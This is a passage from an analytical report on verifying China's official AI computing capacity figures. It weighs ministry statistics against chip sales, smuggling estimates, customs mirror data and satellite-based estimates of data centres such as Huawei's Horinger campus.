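The ministry may no longer use this method for its quarterly figures. It announced the total for the end of September 2026 on 20 October, which is very soon for market researchers to have complete shipment data. The figures more likely come at least partly from data-centre operators' reports. The five-year plan doesn't specify the method. Notes under its table of targets specify which companies count towards revenue and investment, but no note covers intelligent computing capacity, not even to give its number format.

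The choice of method affects whether the figure includes several kinds of chip whose status is unclear. Neither the plan nor the white paper's method mentions military sites or illegal imports, so the table gives only their likely treatment.

| Chips | If the total comes from sales data | If it comes from operators' reports |
|---|---|---|
| More than six years old | Left out | Included while operators still list them |
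| Delivered but not yet running | Included | Depends on local practice |
| At military sites | Included if bought from ordinary sellers | Probably left out |
| Illegally imported | Mostly left out | Included if the owner reports them |
| Rented in other countries | Left out | Probably left out |

Local figures vary in how they treat unfinished sites. CAICT's 2025 report gives Shenzhen's capacity as more than 62 EFLOPS "built and under construction", while its figure for Shanghai, 100 EFLOPS in July 2025, has no such qualification. If the ministry added up city totals like Shenzhen's without correcting them, the national figure would include capacity that hadn't been built yet.

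Operators' reports could include illegally imported chips, because an owner can report a speed in EFLOPS without naming the chip. A company with smuggled Blackwell chips could count them in its total without admitting that it has them, or it could decide that leaving them out was safer.

Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are almost certainly missing from the administration's total. 高 and 向 report that more than 85 percent of the total is in the eight hubs and three further zones in China, which leaves less than 15 percent for every other Chinese city. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand, the total omits the computing power behind one of China's best models, and a treaty that relied on the total would omit it too.

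The state can directly observe only part of the capacity it reports. By the end of July 2026, its national monitoring platform covered 1,450 of the 2,450 EFLOPS, or 59 percent. The figure for the other 1,000 EFLOPS must come from another source, such as reports by companies or local officials. The five-year plan calls for more automated monitoring of computing facilities, which could provide a test like the one on air pollution. If a city's reported capacity fell sharply on the day it joined the platform, that would suggest its earlier figures were inflated.

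The regional figures also do not appear to be comparable over time. The eight hubs had about 174 EFLOPS of AI capacity in March 2025, or 23 percent of the ministry's total. By June 2026 they had almost 90 percent of the data institute's total, according to Internet Info Agency. If these shares were comparable, AI capacity in the rest of China would have fallen from 574 EFLOPS to roughly 240 during a building boom. More likely, officials drew the hubs' boundaries more widely or counted the earlier figure differently.

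### Are the chips in use?

The ministry reported an "overall rack utilization rate" of 71.4 percent for June 2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026). Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) calls this the "overall utilization rate of computing facilities", which sounds like the share of computing power in use. The figure is probably the share of racks that contain equipment, a standard statistic for Chinese data centres.

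The share of full racks, 71.4 percent, is almost no guide to how many AI chips are idle. Empty racks add nothing to the 2,185 EFLOPS, full racks may contain chips that nobody is using, and the rate also covers ordinary servers. Multiplying 2,185 by 71.4 percent therefore doesn't give the capacity in use.

CAICT's 2025 report acknowledges that use varies widely among AI computing centres and singles out those built by local governments or state-owned investment companies. It describes a tendency to emphasise construction and neglect operation, and urges local governments not to rush into low-grade projects that duplicate one another. This criticism is more credible because CAICT is under the ministry that promotes the construction, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem. But the report doesn't give the national share of chips that are idle, and some local centres are well used.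 It says one in Ningbo has had more than 80 percent of its capacity in use since opening in January 2023.

Large companies, by contrast, complain of too little computing power. Tencent's head of cloud computing, Tang Daosheng, said in June 2026 that the company had never had quite enough, according to *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂* (杨, 2026). Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 percent in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, and missed its target. Its president blamed a shortage of chips to buy.

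Idle centres and a shortage can exist together. CAICT says that training a large general model takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, whereas many local centres have a capacity of around 100 petaFLOPS, equivalent to about 100 H100s. A hundred such idle centres would add 10 EFLOPS to the national total without giving Tencent a suitable place to train a large model. The centres could be used to fine-tune smaller models or answer users' questions, if customers wanted to do that work in those cities and could run their software on the chips.

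The government is trying to connect this scattered supply with demand. An action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, calls for common standards for linking public computing centres nationwide by 2028. A deputy director of the national supercomputing centre in Taiyuan told Huanqiu that joining a shared network let the centre offer its idle capacity elsewhere. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) still lists the mismatch between supply and demand among the problems that increasingly hold the industry back.

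Even busy chips run well below their rated speed. CAICT considers 40 to 50 percent of peak a good result for a training cluster. As an illustration, if half of China's AI chips were busy and ran at 40 percent of their peak, the 2,185 EFLOPS would yield 437 EFLOPS of actual computation.

### Does China have 6,000 times the computing power it shows?

The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a very large set of equations in FP64. The Star reported that the ministry's 1,882 EFLOPS was over 6,000 times China's computing power on that list, and that some experts suspected a "dark pool" of compute. The ratio implies that the listed Chinese machines total about 0.3 EFLOPS.

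The comparison is between rated FP16 speeds and measured FP64 speeds. The Star acknowledged the difference in formats and estimated that 1,882 EFLOPS would equal between 120 and 230 in the Top500's format. That conversion alone cuts the ratio to about 400 to 700. The Star's estimate may still be too high, because some AI chips are very slow in FP64. Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 teraFLOP/s in FP16 and 1 in FP64, so if all 1,882 EFLOPS came from H20s, the FP64 total would be about 13 EFLOPS.

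The rest of the gap mostly comes from coverage. The ministry counts AI chips across the country, while the Top500 includes only machines whose owners run the test and submit the result, which cloud companies seldom do. The same comparison would make the United States look just as secretive. If it has half of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide, its AI chips are rated at about 7,400 EFLOPS in FP16, about 4,000 times the measured speed of El Capitan.

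China did hold back some supercomputers, though. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500, said in 2023 that Chinese institutions were once keen to take part but had stopped submitting their most advanced machines amid political tensions and American export controls. A detailed entry could show American officials which parts to restrict next. China's fastest machine on the November 2025 list was still below 0.1 EFLOPS.

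A far faster supercomputer, LineShine in Shenzhen, became public in June 2026. It had reached 2.198 EFLOPS in the Top500 test, compared with El Capitan's 1.809, and the result was intended for submission to the list (Dongarra, 2026, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*). Its designers began work on the hardware in 2023 and used Chinese processors without separate AI chips. The machine shows that the Top500 had badly understated what China could build.

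LineShine's theoretical peak is 2.7 EFLOPS in FP64, 5.4 in FP32 and 11 in FP16. Machines can rank differently by theoretical peak than by measured speed. El Capitan has a slightly higher FP64 peak, at 2.74 EFLOPS, but LineShine was faster in the test because it achieved 81 percent of its peak and El Capitan only 66 percent.

Adding LineShine would bring the total for China's listed machines to about 2.5 EFLOPS. The ministry's total for June 2026 would then be under 900 times the listed total, down from 6,000 times in the spring, even though the ministry's total had grown in the meantime. The ratio is a poor measure of hidden computing power because one announcement can change it this much.

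LineShine's 11 EFLOPS in FP16 equals half a percent of the ministry's June total, so it hardly affects the figure. The ministry may not count it, because CAICT's 2021 categories separate supercomputers from AI computing. But LineShine's processors have built-in circuits for AI, and its operators use it for both kinds of work. The disclosure was also incomplete, since Dongarra's report doesn't identify the processors' manufacturer or the manufacturing process.

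## Can chip sales and customs records check a national total?

Outsiders can add up the chips that China bought and made and compare the sum with the ministry's total. This is possible because a few companies design most of the world's AI chips, several of them publish audited accounts, and chips that cross a border usually leave a customs record. The method can reveal very large errors in an official figure but is too imprecise to reveal moderate ones. It works worst for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

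### Counting the supply

Estimates of chip imports usually start with sales revenue. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). ChinaTalk puts the number of chips at about 1.5 million, which implies an average price of about $12,000. When a seller doesn't disclose how many chips it sold, Epoch AI estimates the number from earnings reports, company statements, analysts and the press. If it divides revenue by a price that is 10 percent too high, its count will be about 9 percent too low.

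The supply count that ChinaTalk published in 2026 has four parts, all in H100-equivalents:

| Source of the computing power | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | about 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

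The ranges are 90% intervals, except the one for rented chips, for which ChinaTalk gives no confidence level. The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. That would be the right interval only if all four estimates erred in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, the interval should be closer to 2.2 to 4.0 million. However, ChinaTalk says in the same article that it is confident only "within an order of magnitude", which is much looser than either range.

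Legal imports are the firmest part because the sellers are listed companies. They also show why counting chips isn't enough. China bought nearly 13 times as many H20s as H800s, but the H20s add less than twice as much to the total, because Nvidia had cut their arithmetic speed so far. (They have plenty of memory bandwidth, so they are much better at answering users' questions than their rating suggests.)

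Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic total, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. The main uncertainty is how to convert each chip to H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk warns that Chinese chips may not deliver their advertised speed. Such a shortfall would matter a great deal for training a model but less for checking the ministry's total, which probably also uses rated speeds.

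Even the number of chips is uncertain. ChinaTalk's count implies that about 4.8 million AI chips had reached or been made in China over all the years it covers. Market data cited by CAICT put purchases in 2024 alone at just over 2.7 million. Both could be right if the market data include many slow, cheap chips, which would add little to a total in H100-equivalents.

### Chips rented abroad

The largest item in the count is also the least certain. ChinaTalk started from known projects, above all a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor involving Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It added ranges for Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia and for data centres elsewhere, then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. The million chips are the middle result of a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for the uncertain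 inputs. If the inputs are guesses, the range of results reflects only the spread of those guesses.

ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves firms headquartered in China, and none would say. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, and ChinaTalk wants the government to adopt a similar rule.

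Chips that an American company owns in Johor and rents to ByteDance count toward a different country's total depending on the method. A customs database counts them in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns chips to the companies that own them, so it would list these under an American owner. Its documentation, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, states that it "tracks ownership, not usage". ChinaTalk includes them in China's total, along with some chips that American customers could rent instead.

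ChinaTalk doubts that China can train large models on chips rented abroad, because signals take too long to travel that far. A commenter objected that distance shouldn't prevent training, and is probably right. The chips in a training cluster exchange data constantly with one another, but they don't need constant contact with an engineer in Beijing. The White House's claim that Moonshot used chips in Thailand also suggests that any estimate of what China can train should include rented chips.

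### Did the demand estimate confirm the count?

ChinaTalk's companion article reached the same 2.8 million by estimating how much work China's chips do. Most of ChinaTalk's calculation fits in three lines:

chips for serving users = 237,000 running at any moment ÷ 55% busy ≈ 431,000

chips in service = 431,000 + 128,000 for training ≈ 558,000

all chips = 558,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million

The agreement is weak support because the result depends heavily on the 20 percent figure, which comes from conversations and the range others have proposed. ChinaTalk says each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000, but that is the average change as the share rises from 10 percent, where the total is 5.6 million, to 30 percent, where it is 1.9 million. One point changes the total by about 140,000 near 20 percent and by 500,000 between 10 and 11 percent.

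The last line also appears to count idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20 percent as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment. But the 558,000 chips already include idle ones, because the calculation divides by 55 percent and assumes that training chips work for only four months of the year. On average, about 271,000 chips are busy at any moment, with 237,000 serving users and 34,000 training models. Dividing 271,000 by 20 percent gives a fleet of just under 1.4 million, half the published 2.8 million. To reach the published figure, the share in use would have to be a little under 10 percent, which is below the range ChinaTalk considers plausible.

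The number of chips in use is also uncertain. ChinaTalk is least confident in its estimate of 45,000 chips for surveillance, military-related work and industry, and it puts Chinese companies' use of AI services at about 40 percent of the American level. If China does more of this work than ChinaTalk thinks, the demand estimate would move closer to the supply count. For now, the supply count has little independent support.

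### How many chips were smuggled?

Official import figures miss many smuggled chips, although their owners may still report them to the ministry. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an early estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). It put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Those chips would provide about 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year, although the share could be anywhere from 1 to 40 percent.

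Epoch AI's newer estimate puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 together at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two kinds of evidence. Indictments and press investigations give some idea of how many chips left legitimate sales channels, and reporters' interviews with Chinese dealers give some idea of how many were on sale. A smuggled chip normally passes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

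The known cases involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90 percent of these come from an indictment of employees of the American server maker Supermicro and press reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The Megaspeed figure comes from comparing the company's imports, which Bloomberg reported as at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, with the equivalent of about 86,000 that Nvidia's own checks found at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the other 50,000 went to China.

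Epoch AI then has to guess what share of smuggling gets detected. Its middle assumption is about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If half of the 282,000 reached China, the total would be about 560,000 at a detection rate of a quarter, 1.4 million at a tenth and 180,000 at four-fifths. Epoch AI's simulation gives a similar range, with a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

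For the Chinese end of the trade, it multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The inputs are very uncertain. A dealer might sell anywhere from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate is about 700,000 chips, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averages the two simulations, giving more weight to the evidence from indictments. The combined interval has a low end of 290,000, higher than that of either simulation. Averaging narrows the interval because two independent estimates are unlikely to be badly wrong in the same direction. But Epoch AI acknowledges that the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence, so the estimates aren't fully independent and the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

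The three published estimates overlap, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate because they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI took part of its method from CNAS. ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as an H100, although many were older A100s. Epoch AI converts the same CNAS figure to 103,000 H100-equivalents. For the two years together, Epoch AI's total is 47 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in H100-equivalents but only 23 percent higher in chips, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were powerful Blackwells.

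A single indictment can also change the estimate. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 figure from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro indictment became public. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown's CSET, interviewed by Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, described the known cases as a minimum and said it makes a big difference whether 50 or 90 percent of smuggling is hidden. With 282,000 known chips, the total would be 564,000 if 50 percent is hidden and 2.8 million if 90 percent is. Epoch AI is right not to treat the known cases as a strict minimum, since courts haven't yet ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China.

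### Comparing two countries' records

When Malaysia sells a server to China, both countries' customs offices should record it. Economists call these paired records mirror trade data, and a large gap between them suggests that at least one side's records are incomplete. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

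Smuggled chips can appear in China's records because American export controls aren't Chinese law. Epoch AI notes that selling the restricted chips is legal within China. Importers there often have little reason to hide them, though exporters elsewhere have a strong reason to do so.

There are several innocent explanations for such a gap:

- Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't. This normally adds a few percent, so it can't turn $0.6 billion into $3.8 billion.
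- A server that leaves Malaysia in December may reach China in January. Over two years this should change the totals only slightly.
- Importers usually record where goods were made, and exporters record where they are sending them. A server built in Malaysia and shipped through Hong Kong could be a Malaysian import in China's records and an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. If this is common, it could explain much of the gap.
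- The two customs offices may classify the same machine differently, or Malaysia may leave out goods that only pass through its ports. Either could also produce a large gap.

An analyst could test the Hong Kong explanation by checking whether Malaysia recorded about $3.2 billion of extra server exports to Hong Kong and other transit ports. Product codes are a harder problem because, as World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* notes, the broad codes in trade data can't separate AI chips from ordinary chips and computers. Some of the missing $3.2 billion may therefore be ordinary servers.

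If the Malaysian gap consisted entirely of AI servers, it would represent roughly 190,000 H100-equivalents at the prices implied by Epoch AI's two largest cases. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times as much, and at those prices it would represent between 95,000 and 130,000. The gap could account for about 15 to 30 percent of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. This makes a total of only a few thousand smuggled chips hard to believe, though it doesn't confirm the estimate.

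Some export records are false. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had seized $12.2 million of falsely declared AI servers (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). That is less than half a percent of the gap, so it is little evidence of how common false declarations are. In November a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). Malaysia's customs officers can inspect individual declarations, so their review could answer many questions that published totals can't.

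Individual trade records have given a very incomplete picture so far. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in all. Relying only on records that name the chips would make smuggling look negligible, but C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

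A surge in trade can mislead in the other direction. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The article raises two possibilities, that Malaysia was building AI data centres or that it was passing chips on to China, and both could be true. The March shipments were worth more than half of the two-year gap, so most of the hardware arriving in Malaysia need not have gone to China.

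### What share of the world's chips is in China?

In October 2026 Epoch AI released a database that uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

ChinaTalk's estimate is close to Epoch AI's. It counts 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, excluding rented chips, or 9 percent of the 20 million that Epoch AI had counted worldwide. With rented chips, the share is 14 percent. But ChinaTalk took its data on Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sales largely from Epoch AI, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

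An earlier method gave China a larger share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) added up known large clusters and put 75 percent of their performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, using Epoch AI's cluster data, warned that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are a lower bound. China's share could still be below 15 percent, because the data may also be missing clusters in other countries. The customs database is more likely to include chips in small or secret data centres, provided that someone declared them at the border. But it may still place a chip in Malaysia after the chip has left without a record.

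### Does the ministry's total match?

The ministry reported 1,590 EFLOPS, labeled FP16, for the end of 2025. At 989 teraFLOP/s per chip, that equals about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk apparently reached its count without this figure, since a reader brought it up in the comments afterwards.

| What the total covers | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese chips | 1.37 |
| The ministry's total | 1.61 |
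| Legal imports, Chinese chips and smuggled chips | 1.82 |
| All of these and chips rented abroad | 2.85 |

The units are close enough to compare. ChinaTalk rates chips by their 8-bit speed and the ministry rates them by their 16-bit (FP16) speed, but most of the important chips, like the H100, are about twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit. An H20, for example, is worth 0.15 of an H100 in either format.

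The ministry's total is 12 percent below ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies a similar number. It describes 300,000 H100-equivalents as a quarter of China's legal and domestic supply, which puts that supply at about 1.2 million. Adding the report's 660,000 smuggled chips gives about 1.9 million.

This is good evidence that the ministry used the number format it says it did. If the 1,590 EFLOPS were in an 8-bit format, they would equal 800,000 H100s, which is below the low ends of ChinaTalk's ranges. If they were in FP32, they would equal about 24 million H100s, more than all the AI chips in the world at the time.

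The match is much weaker evidence that the total is accurate. ChinaTalk's ranges for chips inside China add up to between 1.15 million and 3.0 million, so the ministry could have reported anything from about 1,140 to 2,980 EFLOPS without contradicting the count. If the true number were at the bottom of that range, the ministry would have overstated capacity by 40 percent, and if it were at the top, almost half the chips would be missing from the official total.

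Two errors could also cancel each other out. Suppose the ministry left out all the smuggled chips but included 240,000 H100-equivalents in data centres that were still under construction. Its total would again be 1.6 million. Outsiders would need a breakdown by chip type or site to detect this, and the ministry hasn't published one.

The counts may not be independent either. CAICT's 2021 method estimated capacity from research companies' shipment data. If the ministry still does this, it and ChinaTalk are adding up roughly the same sales, and a mistake in the sales data would affect both totals. Their agreement would be more convincing if the ministry's total came from data-centre operators' reports.

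The official figure almost certainly leaves out rented chips, which raise ChinaTalk's total by 77 percent. A treaty that assigned duties based on compute use but relied on the ministry's figure could therefore miss more than a third of the relevant compute.

### Could purchases explain the doubling in late 2025?

The ministry's total rose from 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 to 1,590 at the end of the year, an increase equal to about 810,000 H100s. Roughly doubling in six months wasn't extraordinary by global standards. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about 1.8-fold every six months. But Chinese companies couldn't buy chips as freely as others. The United States restricted H20 exports to China in April, and when it relented in July, China restricted imports of the chip.

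The increase would therefore have had to come almost entirely from Chinese and smuggled chips. Spreading ChinaTalk's domestic total evenly over 2024 and 2025 gives 226,000 H100-equivalents for the last six months. But output was probably rising, and if it grew as fast as world chip sales, about 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the figure would be 395,000. Half of the year's smuggled chips would add 156,000 by ChinaTalk's estimate or 240,000 by Epoch AI's.

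Together these sources account for between 380,000 and 640,000 H100-equivalents, or 47 to 78 percent of the official increase. Smuggling near the top of Epoch AI's range for 2025 could fill the gap, so the count doesn't rule out the official increase. But if the central estimates are right, some of the increase probably came from chips already in China.

Subtracting the new chips from ChinaTalk's year-end count supports this. It leaves between 1.2 and 1.4 million chips in June, when the ministry's total equalled only 800,000. The ministry had apparently missed at least a third of the chips in the country, but it had almost caught up by December.

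Installation delays would produce some of this pattern. Sales databases such as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* count chips that companies have sold or shipped, while an operator may not report them until they are running. But a constant delay wouldn't explain all of it, because if the ministry always counted chips six months after delivery, its December total would have matched the June stock of 1.2 to 1.4 million, but it reported 1.6 million. Either installation sped up or the ministry began to include operators it had previously left out. If it widened its coverage, the official growth rate for 2025 is too high even if both totals are correct.

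A much larger delay may be building up now. According to the commentator Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, Reuters reported that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile amounts to about 590 EFLOPS, or 23 percent of the ministry's total for September 2026. If Beijing approved the shipments and companies installed the chips within one quarter, the official total could rise by that much. An analyst who compared the increase only with the same quarter's sales would wrongly suspect the ministry of inventing it.

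## Can satellite images and electricity data check a data centre?

Chips use no power in storage but turn large amounts of electricity into heat when they train models. A big data centre therefore needs so much cooling equipment that it shows up in satellite images. Analysts count the cooling units to estimate how much electricity the site can use, and from that, roughly how many chips it could run. The electricity estimate is fairly good, but the chip estimate is much weaker because a building can look the same whichever chips are inside.

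### From a photograph to FLOP/s

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find data centres through news reports, permits and images of newly cleared land. They look for large cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and a substation, which warehouses and factories rarely have together.

They then count the units and fans on images that show details of 30 centimetres or less. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove. Nearly all the electricity that a server uses ends up as heat, so

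IT power = number of cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the most electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The whole site needs more than the IT power, so Epoch AI normally adds 20 percent to it for companies such as Google and Amazon and 40 percent for others.

At Google's data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

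Few estimates will be that close. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI had a reference value, the model's results fell between 77 and 118 percent of it, but the researchers had used the reference data to tune the model, so this range probably overstates its accuracy. Epoch AI estimates that an IT power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time, so a site put at 100 megawatts would usually have between 71 and 140.

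Mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Analysts then divide the IT power by the power needed per chip, including the chip's share of the server and network. They seldom know which chips a site uses, so Epoch AI normally assumes the kind its owner was acquiring about a quarter earlier. The table shows how much the estimate depends on this assumption for a site with 100 megawatts of IT power.

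| Chip | IT power per chip, kilowatts | Number of chips | H100-equivalents | EFLOPS, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.45 | 69,000 | 69,000 | 137 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1.5 | 66,000 | 50,000 | 99 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, in GB200 servers | 2.1 | 48,000 | 120,000 | 237 |

The Nvidia rows use Nvidia's power ratings and Epoch AI's allowances for other equipment. The Huawei row uses Epoch AI's figures for the Horinger site, discussed below. An analyst who measured the power perfectly but mistook Blackwells for 910Cs would still report less than half the true compute.

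### Permits and company statements

Other documents can narrow the range. American developers usually need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application lists their number and capacity. Generators often cover a site's full load, but at some of the largest sites they cover much less, so an analyst who relied on them alone could underestimate the load.

OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, is unusually well documented. Epoch AI found six estimates of the total power of each building there, including its own models and direct reports, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147. The types and numbers of chips at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, have been disclosed (Cottier, 2026, *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*), so the least certain step is unnecessary there.

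Company announcements need more care when they describe plans. In August 2026 the Chinese company Envision announced that it had completed what it called the world's largest single-site AI computing facility, in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) gives its design capacity as 1 million petaFLOPS, or 1,000 EFLOPS, with room for up to 1 million AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put the site at 118 megawatts and 48,000 H100-equivalents when it began operating in November. 48,000 H100s provide about 47 EFLOPS in FP16 or 95 in FP8, at most a tenth of the design capacity.

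The announcement may accurately describe what the building could one day hold, but adding 1,000 EFLOPS to China's total would raise it by almost 40 percent. Inner Mongolia has many such plans, and Trivium China (2026) reported in May that projects already in operation made up only 7.46 percent of the region's planned investment in computing.

### Huawei's data centre in Horinger

Huawei has a data centre campus in Horinger, a district on the edge of Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that the campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

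The images show three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings where villages used to be. The northern zone has few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it probably doesn't house powerful AI chips and left it out. In the other two zones they found four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling equipment.

Satellite images also showed that some buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. Others show coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, one building was operating by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August 2026.

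Public statements provided some details that the images couldn't show. China Daily's *Huawei Cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* had reported that the campus would become Huawei's biggest computing hub in North China. Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models. In September 2026 a local government announced that the fourth building had passed a completion filing, and Epoch AI expects it to start operating in December.

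The rest is inference:

| Step | Result | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| IT power of four buildings | 286 megawatts | Visible cooling equipment |
| After allowing for empty racks | 216 megawatts | Reported 76% rack occupancy in the district |
| Three operating buildings | 170 megawatts | Signs of activity in the images |
| Chips | 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs | Huawei's estimated sales, with a four-month delay |
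| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100-equivalents | Huawei's disclosures on chip speed |

The 76 percent is an average for the whole Horinger New Area, which contains many other companies' data centres, so Huawei's racks could be fuller or emptier. The three buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents if all the racks were full and about 54,000 if half were empty.

Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They consider the central estimate plausible partly because it would take only about 11 percent of the 910Cs Huawei is thought to have sold. This comparison shows that Huawei had enough chips, but it can't confirm that they went to Horinger, because the analysts used the same sales data to guess which chips were there.

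Epoch AI's estimates for the other large Huawei site it tracks show how easily this step can go wrong. On 6 November 2026, it cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu data centre from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, although its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts. It had assumed the site used only 910Cs and now assumes a mixture that includes about 84,000 of Nvidia's much slower H20s. Cottier and Bye's article, published six days later, still names Wuhu among the sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, although the revised estimate puts it well below Horinger for now.

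### Is Horinger really so far behind Colossus 2?

According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 is the largest known AI data centre by IT power, at 946 megawatts in September 2026. Horinger's 170 megawatts are 18 percent of that, but its computing capacity is only 7 percent of Colossus 2's. The shares differ because Colossus 2's chips provide about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Horinger's provide about 480.

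The electricity figure limits Horinger's possible capacity even if the assumptions about its Huawei chips are wrong. If Horinger instead ran Nvidia chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, it would have only 18 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, or 24 percent with every rack full. Cottier and Bye's interval corresponds to between 3 and 12 percent. The exact figure of 7 percent could easily be wrong, but Horinger would need several times more cooling than the images show to rival Colossus 2.

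However, checking one site reveals little about a country's total compute. China could have many medium-sized data centres, while the United States has a few enormous ones. Distance between sites makes it harder to train one very large model but has much less effect on the number of users a country can serve.

### Hohhot's reported total

Satellite estimates can also provide a rough check on a city's figures. Xinhua's *呼和浩特绿色算力产业发展观察* (2026) reported in June that Hohhot had more than 125 EFLOPS of computing power in operation, over 96 percent of it for AI. By December the total was 211 EFLOPS, over 97 percent of it for AI, according to People's Daily's *呼和浩特深耕绿色算力新赛道* (2026). AI capacity therefore grew by about 85 EFLOPS in less than six months.

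Satellite images show some of that growth. The building that opened at Horinger between June and August added about 40,000 H100-equivalents, or 40 EFLOPS in FP16. If the city's figures are also in FP16, which neither article states, this building accounts for nearly half the increase.

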